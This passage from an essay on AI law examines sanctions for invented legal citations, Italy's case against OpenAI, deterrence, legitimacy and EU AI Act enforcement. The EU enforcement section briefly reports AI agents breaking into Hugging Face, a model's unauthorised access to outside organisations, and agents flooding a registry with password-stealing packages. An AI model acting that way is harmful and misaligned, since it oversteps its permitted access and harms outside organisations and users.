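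Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains the growth, because better detection should also have uncovered more false citations from earlier years. That argument is only partly convincing, because Charlotin lists decisions, and if nobody noticed a false citation in 2023, there is no decision about it for him to list.

Charlotin's list grew by about three entries a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day from January to October 2026, though the pace has been steady since May, at least for now. If AI use in legal work has kept growing since May, lawyers and litigants may have become more careful. Judges may also have grown tired of writing about the problem.

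Deterrence is probably weak here. Most of these lawyers cited false cases by accident, having chosen not to spend time checking citations they probably thought were genuine. Suppose proper checking takes five hours that a lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 each, or $1,500 in total. The median sanction was $3,000 in the American cases involving lawyers where Vaquill found a dollar figure. A lawyer who cared only about money would then check only if the chance of having to pay was above 50%. The damage to a career can be much greater. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and ordered them to pay $2,500 each.

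Judges often link the size of the sanction to what the lawyer did after somebody noticed the problem. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit charged a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Lawyers who read such decisions learn to confess quickly, which may do little to prevent the original mistake. Some lawyers may have switched from ChatGPT to legal research tools and assumed these were safe. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which such tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time.

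Many of the people involved are also hard to deter by example. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 concern people who represented themselves. They have no law licence to lose, rarely follow legal news and may never go to court again.

### Italy's action against ChatGPT

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, imposed a much stronger sanction on OpenAI than any of these fines. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later, the Garante issued an emergency order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and the company blocked access there. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires a legal basis for collecting personal data, and the Garante doubted that OpenAI had one for the data it collected to train its models.

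On 11 April the Garante listed the changes that would allow ChatGPT to return. OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave Europeans a form to keep their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. It also introduced an age check. ChatGPT was available again by the end of the month.

The order worked quickly because OpenAI was shut out of the entire Italian market until it acted. But it also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Economists used the sudden ban to study how much Italian programmers depended on ChatGPT, and their results conflict.

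Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used records from the code-hosting site GitHub to compare over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, the Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software. Their other activity showed no clear change, and releases soon recovered. Internet users in Italy also turned to tools that hide their location, which let them get around the ban.

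A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky 2024), which covered more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison, and measured output in several other ways. Less experienced Italian programmers now appeared about 10% *more* likely to produce something in the first two days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work improved. Experienced programmers did slightly less of their routine work, such as fixing bugs. One explanation is that ChatGPT in 2023 made many mistakes in code, which beginners struggled to notice and correct.

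*Beyond Code* (2025) compared open-source developers in Italy with similar ones elsewhere over the whole ban. Unlike the other two studies, it found a 6.4% fall in productivity, which disappeared when the service returned. The three studies used different groups, periods and measures, and programmers could still use other AI tools such as GitHub Copilot. Together, the studies suggest that the ban caused a short and fairly small disruption, whose overall direction is uncertain.

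The Garante continued its investigation and in January 2024 formally accused OpenAI of violating the GDPR. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, it fined the company €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, explained its use of data poorly, and failed to check users' ages or report the March 2023 data breach to the Garante. It also faulted OpenAI for not running an information campaign it had ordered in 2023, and told the company to run a six-month one on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

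The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Pe and Pollina reported for Reuters that the Garante took OpenAI's "cooperative stance" into account when setting the fine. The fine was roughly 0.4% of OpenAI's revenue that year, which was reportedly about $3.7 billion. On its own, a fine of that size would hardly have persuaded a fast-growing company to delay a launch.

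OpenAI appealed the fine and never had to pay it. A judge in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a financial guarantee, and the court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. Newman (2026), in *OpenAI sees Italian court overturn €15m GDPR decision*, notes that it had been the first fine against a generative AI developer under the EU's data protection rules.

The judgment depended on which country's regulator had authority. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company whose main European office is in one member state deals mainly with that state's regulator on matters that affect several countries. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante made its accusations, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European establishment. The Tribunale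 di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland.

The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date. Judge Damiana Colla rejected that argument. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the change comes before a final decision. Otherwise, she reasoned, a court would have to examine the nature of each violation just to find out who could investigate it.

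The judge did not need to consider OpenAI's nine other objections. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) stresses that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Other developers therefore cannot learn from the annulment whether they may train on personal data in the same way.

In the crackdown theory's terms, OpenAI left the target group after the investigation started. It may not have planned this, since it founded the Irish company in March 2023, a few days before the ban. But another developer could open an office in a country with a more patient regulator and hope for the same result.

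Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reported that no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. OpenAI has therefore had to pay nothing so far for any violations in those months. The article nevertheless credits the ban and the investigations in other countries with pushing OpenAI and its competitors to open European offices and publish privacy policies. That is plausible, but some of these companies might have done so anyway as their European business grew.

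In the article's other successes, regulators put pressure on the companies directly. Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year after the Irish regulator intervened, and X agreed to stop using such posts to train Grok after the regulator took it to court. Neither case therefore shows that Italy's treatment of OpenAI deterred anyone. The case of the Chinese company DeepSeek is evidence against deterrence. DeepSeek offered its chatbot in Italy almost two years after the ChatGPT ban without satisfying the Garante's demands, and the Garante banned it too.

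### Deterrence and chilling effects

A company may also respond to an example by giving up a lawful practice. From the outside, this chilling effect can look the same as deterrence. OpenAI's new opt-out form, for instance, might have ended a violation or gone beyond what the law required. No court has ruled on the substance of the Italian case, so nobody can say for certain which it did.

Uncertainty about a rule can deter lawful conduct and fail to deter illegal conduct. Suppose a lawful product earns a company $10 million, and the agency is certain to investigate it. If the company sees a 30% chance that a court will wrongly declare the product illegal and impose a $50 million fine, its expected loss is $15 million. That is more than the product earns, so the company withdraws it. Another company whose practice is illegal may continue if it thinks the agency will probably lose. A clearer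 rule would improve both decisions. A larger fine would deter the second company, but it would also make the first more cautious.

To separate deterrence from a chilling effect, researchers would need to measure an unlawful practice and a similar lawful one before and after an enforcement action, both among companies it did not target and in a comparison group it could not affect. GEMA's victory over OpenAI in Munich would suit such a study. Every month, researchers could ask several companies' chatbots for the words of 100 protected songs and 100 that are old enough for anyone to copy, both in Germany and in a country without such a ruling. If only the protected lyrics disappeared in Germany, that would be deterrence, whereas new refusals to provide old folk songs there would be a chilling effect.

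The FTC's reversal of its order against Rytr offers another chance to test whether action against one company deters others. If competitors removed similar review-writing tools in late 2024 and restored them in 2026, the original order probably had a chilling effect.

Training data is harder to study from outside. Disclosures under California's AB 2013 could show whether developers stopped using pirated books after the *Bartz* settlement, but a summary as short as xAI's will not reveal much. Companies could also explain why they dropped a product, but researchers would need to check those explanations against internal records, because a company that opposes a rule has an incentive to blame it for decisions made for other reasons.

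It is not known how often court filings cite invented cases. Researchers could estimate this by drawing a random sample of filings every few months and checking whether each cited case exists, rather than relying on judges to notice and write about the problem.

An agency could also build a test into its enforcement, much as the Belgian police did. It could pick 40 of 100 chatbot companies at random, announce that it will audit their advertising, and compare them with the other 60 a year later. Fewer unsupported claims per company in the first group would be evidence of deterrence. If those companies had also dropped claims they could prove, the agency would know its warning had gone too far.

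## Whether rules made this way deserve acceptance

Fear of a fine can make a company obey a rule it considers unjust, but the law also depends on people who obey because they accept it. Legitimacy is what gives people reason to accept a rule or decision even when it goes against them.

Researchers could find out whether AI developers accept the law on training data by asking them. Whether developers *should* accept it is a separate question, which depends on how courts and agencies made that law. The two answers can differ because people sometimes resent fair rules and put up with unfair ones.

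### Tyler's study of obedience

The psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) gives the best-known answer to the factual question. In 1984 his interviewers telephoned 1,575 people in Chicago and asked how often they sped, littered, shoplifted or broke other everyday laws. They also asked whether people expected the police to catch them, thought the behaviour was wrong, and felt obliged to obey the authorities. A year later they interviewed 804 of the same people again, some of whom had dealt with the police or a court in the meantime.

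People who felt obliged to obey the law reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler allowed for their moral views and fear of punishment. Fear of punishment made less difference than either moral views or the sense of obligation. Among people who had dealt with officials, fair treatment did more than a favourable result to maintain respect for the authorities. They judged fairness by whether officials let them state their case, behaved honestly and seemed to be trying to reach the right decision.

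The study relied on what people said about themselves, and it could not fully separate cause from effect, since law-abiding people may think better of the police to begin with. In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the later research and found little proof that fairer treatment causes people to break fewer laws.

The findings are even less certain to apply to companies. A company cannot feel respect for a court, and its managers answer to shareholders. Tyler asked about small offences, whereas Anthropic faced possible damages of billions of dollars, and a judge's courtesy probably matters little by comparison. Still, people make a company's decisions. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that Australian nursing homes complied better after inspections in which managers felt that the inspectors trusted them. But a nursing home manager meets the inspector in person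 and can fix many problems herself, while the executives of a large AI developer mostly deal with regulators through lawyers. Tyler and Steven Blader also found that employees follow company rules more willingly when they consider their employer fair, but this could help a company whose rules break the law as much as one that wants to obey it.

Officials can also win acceptance without deserving it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the term "thin legality" for the outward forms of law, such as public rules and consistent routines. These forms can make people regard an authority as legitimate before anyone has settled who gave it the right to rule. Judging whether rules deserve acceptance therefore requires a standard other than acceptance itself.

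### Fuller's requirements

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Rex starts by deciding each dispute separately, without rules. He later writes a code but keeps it secret, makes rules for things people have already done, and changes the law so often that nobody can follow it. Fuller concluded that law must be general, public, clear, consistent, stable, possible to obey and prospective (applying only to future conduct), and that officials must apply the rules they announced. He argued that nobody can have a duty to obey a rule that was secret or did not exist when they acted.

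| Requirement | Appeals court precedent | Agency consent order | Statute with a later starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Covers later cases with similar facts | Binds one company | Covers everyone it describes |
| Public | Yes | Yes, but often without saying which facts mattered | Yes |
| Prospective | For everyone except the parties | New duties, but usually over past conduct | Yes |
| Stable | Usually for years | Until a new majority changes it | Until the legislature changes it |

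Confidential settlements do worse than anything in the table, since outsiders cannot read their terms. Court rulings do fairly well except on prospectivity. Fuller accepted this weakness because a judge still has to settle the dispute when the law is unclear. He was much stricter about criminal law, and the American doctrine of fair notice is similarly stricter in criminal cases.

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a ruler could meet all of Fuller's requirements and still make wicked laws. He pointed out that poisoners also have rules for doing their work well. Fuller's list also leaves out two things that matter for AI law.

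One objection to rules made this way is that they can treat companies unequally. A small company that an agency sued because it was an easy target usually has no constitutional defence, but it can still reasonably ask why it must follow a rule that its richer competitors ignore.

The other is democratic authority, meaning that people whom voters can remove should make the rule or be able to change it. As Sonia Katyal notes in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, American courts have generally deferred to legislatures. Judges in the AI copyright cases have some democratic authority, because they apply a statute that Congress wrote and could amend. But Congress put the four fair use factors into the law in 1976, without considering how they should apply to chatbots.

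### The argument that cases should come first

Some scholars think that AI law should develop mainly through lawsuits. The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the future needs protection from the law more than the law needs changes to cope with the future. Jamison and Chelle (2026), in *America’s AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, are more cautious but see similar advantages. The argument runs roughly as follows:

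1. Nobody can predict how a new technology will develop, or how people will use it, well enough to write detailed rules for it.
2. Legislatures that write such rules early fix their mistakes in place, because statutes are hard to repeal.
3. Courts wait for a real injury, hear evidence about it and can correct themselves in later cases.
4. Courts should therefore apply existing general law first, and legislatures should add new law only where it has clearly failed.

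### Forecasts and lasting mistakes

Dickinson's case against forecasting comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Much of the knowledge a lawmaker needs is scattered among millions of people, who often cannot put it into words and may not know what they want until they have to choose. One of Dickinson's examples is early elevator laws, such as the one Minnesota passed in 1901, which required licensed elevator operators only in cities with more than 50,000 people.

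The EU's AI Act is a more recent example. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the act's drafters first had single-purpose systems in mind and added rules for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared. Developers of the most advanced models must report "serious incidents", but the definition, which includes deaths, major disruption of infrastructure and serious harm to property, was meant for the earlier kind of product. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, only harm to property could plausibly apply, and lawyers tend to read that as physical damage.

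But judges also have to make forecasts. Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether books written with AI would hurt human authors, and neither had much data on sales. A legislature could have commissioned a study of the effect on sales.

The claim that early statutes preserve mistakes is partly true. Dickinson's main example is the overuse of the 1986 hacking law, but the courts took 35 years to curb it, so the example also counts against relying on courts. Schauer pointed out that precedents preserve mistakes too. A legislature can give a law an expiry date, which a court cannot do when it interprets a statute.

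Legislatures have also revised their AI laws quickly. Colorado replaced its AI act before the act took effect. The EU amended its law to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business news service Yicai). The amendments also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

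Dickinson also warns that new laws give officials more chances to pursue their enemies. He cites Robert Jackson, the attorney general and later Supreme Court justice, who feared that prosecutors would choose a person first and look for a crime afterwards. The danger is real, but vague general laws increase it. The FTC punished Rytr and then cleared it under the same wording of Section 5. A statute that specified what a review-writing tool may do would have made the outcome depend less on who was in office.

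### People who are absent from court

The strongest argument for letting courts make these rules is that they examine evidence. In the Ross case, the judge compared thousands of headnotes with the opinions they summarised, which no legislature would do. But the evidence concerns only people who have a legal claim and bring it. Yu and Hutson sorted federal AI opinions, starting from a scholar's list of the main problems AI poses for policymakers, and found no litigation about certifying that AI systems are safe and no significant number of cases about workers displaced by AI. A translator who loses her customers to a chatbot usually has no claim unless a developer copied her work. The judge who decides whether training is fair use hears mostly from developers and copyright owners, although the ruling may also affect the translator.

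Jamison and Chelle acknowledge that lawsuits are slow and expensive and place the burden of making the law on the parties. They add that a few courts, mainly in California and New York, have outsized influence. A translator in Ohio has a say in who those judges are only through her votes for president and the Senate.

Courts correct themselves, but they need another suitable case first. AI developers replace their models several times a year, so a correction as slow as the one after the Betamax ruling may concern products that no longer exist.

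Some disputes are about how to divide a benefit, which courts have few ways to do. A legislature could let developers train on any published book, charge them a fee and share the money among authors. A judge applying fair use has to decide whether the copying was lawful. If it was not, the judge can sometimes order continuing payments instead of a ban, but cannot set up a payment system for authors who never sued. People who lose in a legislature can campaign to change the result, but those who were not parties to a lawsuit usually cannot appeal the ruling.

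Dickinson would answer that organised industries tend to get the laws they want. When New York limited the hours of women elevator operators in 1919, some of the women complained that the real purpose was to give their jobs to men. Katyal raises a related concern that minorities may need judges to protect them because they lack the votes to win elsewhere. These are good reasons not to trust legislatures too far, but money also helps in court, where a rich defendant can settle the cases it expects to lose.

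On balance, the argument works when existing law gives injured people a claim and money can repair the injury, as in a dispute over copied headnotes. It fails when nobody has a claim, or when the first injury might be too large for any company to pay for. Dickinson himself allows for new law that is "rare, modest, and general". A short statute requiring developers to report dangerous incidents might qualify, and would give courts better evidence later.

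### China's selected cases

In the United States, the parties largely determine which disputes become precedents. China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, selects from cases that judges have already decided. Its staff edit the rulings they want other courts to follow and publish them in several categories, which Supreme People's Court Monitor describes in *2025 Year-End Supreme People’s Court Typical Cases*.

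*Guiding cases* have the most force. The court's adjudication committee approves each one, and judges who meet similar facts should refer to its main points. A former judge of the court called them "de facto binding". *Reference cases* rank below them. The court opened a database of these in 2024, and it held 5,216 by late December 2025. *Typical cases* are older and less formal. No official text defines or ranks them, but lower courts and company lawyers study them as signs of policy. The court often chooses them together with prosecutors, regulators or bodies such as the Women's Federation. The court's president, Zhang Jun, prefers this method because formal interpretations take longer to write and are harder for the public to understand.

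Several of the typical cases selected by China's Supreme People's Court concern generative AI. In May 2025 the court selected a ruling that an AI-generated voice had infringed a voice actor's personality rights, the National Law Review reported. Its April list included a dispute over AI face-swapping, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC’s 2024 Typical IP Cases Include AI Face-Swap Ruling* (2025). Lower courts also publish selections. The Beijing Internet Court released eight AI cases in September 2025, but according to the National Law Review, only two had the highest court's endorsement and the others may have limited authority.

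This method answers part of Schauer's objection, because the court can compare many disputes before choosing one as an example. It also stops a wealthy litigant from deciding which judgments become influential, although a party can still settle before the court rules. But outsiders cannot see why the court passed over other rulings, and an edited case may omit facts that mattered. The Communist Party directs the courts, so the choice of cases can serve its economic policy. Zhang told China's legislature in March 2026 that judges had respected the "margin for error" in innovation, and his report used a generative AI case as an example, according to Dang in the *South China Morning Post*. A person who thinks this margin is too generous cannot appeal the selection or vote out the people who made it.

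Selected cases alone did not produce consistent law. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* reports that Chinese courts had sometimes reached different outcomes. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of general guidance covering deepfakes, personal data, algorithmic price discrimination and self-driving car accidents (Lv, *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, 2026). MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) notes that the guidance leaves open whether training on copyrighted works is infringement.

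### How the EU chooses its targets

The EU wrote its rules before it had anyone to enforce them against. Its parliament and member governments adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, but Gao explains that the Commission had to wait a year before using its powers.

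Since 2 August 2026, the EU has been able to inspect AI models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

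*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, gives some idea of how the EU's AI Office chose which companies to question. It describes one set of questions about the safety of the most advanced models and another about copyright and transparency. The second set is aimed especially at companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the office or had not published a summary of their training data. The act requires the summary but not the talks. A company that did everything the act requires could fairly object if the office fined it more heavily for skipping the talks, but it has less reason to object to a letter with questions.

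According to LawAI, the Commission has also said that it will focus on whether companies that signed a code of practice follow it, and that signatories can expect "increased trust". This is a form of selective enforcement, but the Commission announced it in advance and any provider can sign. The policy puts some pressure on companies to accept a code that is formally optional.

The AI Office's recent requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic will test how far the act reaches. They concern the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient. In September, a Commission spokesman had said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU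 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). News reports up to early December mentioned no fines or recalls.

Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. LawAI explains that the act generally applies to models on the EU market, but an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, which gives the Commission a stronger case. The Commission's guidelines extend the definition of a serious incident to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a software registry with packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords.

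The EU's approach gives companies better notice than the American one and has more democratic authority. A court may still have to decide in a first case what the most important words mean, but it will start from a text about general-purpose models rather than a 1914 law about unfair business practices.

### Remedies for unfair selection

American agencies could make their choices fairer without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. Different changes would address different complaints, and most would be inexpensive.

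Published enforcement priorities would help a company that thinks an agency singled it out. The agency could say that it ranks cases by the number of victims, the size of the harm and whether the company ignored a warning. If it then sued a small firm with few customers, people could ask why. The agency would not have to name its targets, but it would give some indication of which violations it is unlikely to pursue. It could also depart from its own priorities, as the Chamber of Commerce warned Colorado might.

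*Advance guidance* addresses the complaint that companies learn a rule only when an agency accuses someone of breaking it. Dunstan, Szóka and Jung (2025), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, urged the FTC to hold public workshops on unfair and deceptive uses of AI, then publish a draft policy statement with examples from past cases. A company that wanted to know the FTC's views had to read more than 200 items on its website, and the agency had deleted some earlier blog posts about AI without explanation. The FTC's July 2026 proposal shows the limits of this remedy, because an agency can announce a doubtful theory in guidance, and no court reviews the theory until someone applies it.

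Companies also learn little about what is allowed when they hear only about the cases an agency brings. The FTC used to publish *closing letters*, in which it explained why it had taken no action after an investigation. Dunstan and colleagues want it to revive the practice. Rytr's competitors would have learned more from a letter about a review-writing tool that the agency had examined and left alone than they did from the order against Rytr. Closing letters would make favouritism easier to spot, because the public could compare the reasons given to different companies. The agency would have to leave out trade secrets, and the letters would not cover its decisions not to investigate at all.

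A *declaratory ruling* helps a company that would otherwise have to break a law to find out what it means. American courts can declare the parties' rights before anyone has suffered harm, but xAI's suit in California shows how hard it is to win on hypothetical facts. Agencies have more freedom than courts. The Administrative Procedure Act lets them issue declaratory orders to remove uncertainty, and the FTC can give advisory opinions on new questions. A company that described its plans honestly and relied on such an opinion would be safe from FTC action until the agency withdrew it. But the company asking the question also chooses the facts, so the agency should invite the company's competitors and customers to comment before it answers.

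*Wider participation* addresses the absence of affected people. Judges already accept *amicus* briefs, but organisations with lawyers write most of them. A judge could invite a brief on behalf of a group that nobody represents, such as translators or users, and explain in the opinion how the brief affected the result. Agencies could help with the cost. From 1975, Congress allowed the FTC to pay people who could not otherwise afford to take part in its rulemaking, but Congress later withdrew that power. Gao notes that in Europe anyone can complain to the AI Office about a model provider, and that whistleblowers have a separate channel. The regulator can still decide not to act on a complaint.

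If an agency could make only one of these changes, closing letters would probably improve equal treatment the most, because they expose the decisions that are now hardest to see. None of the five changes would give a displaced worker a legal claim or set a safety standard where no law requires one, which only legislators can do. Mills reports that two senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, introduced a bill in September 2026 to create an AI Safety Board with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A board with that much power would need published priorities at least as much as the FTC does.
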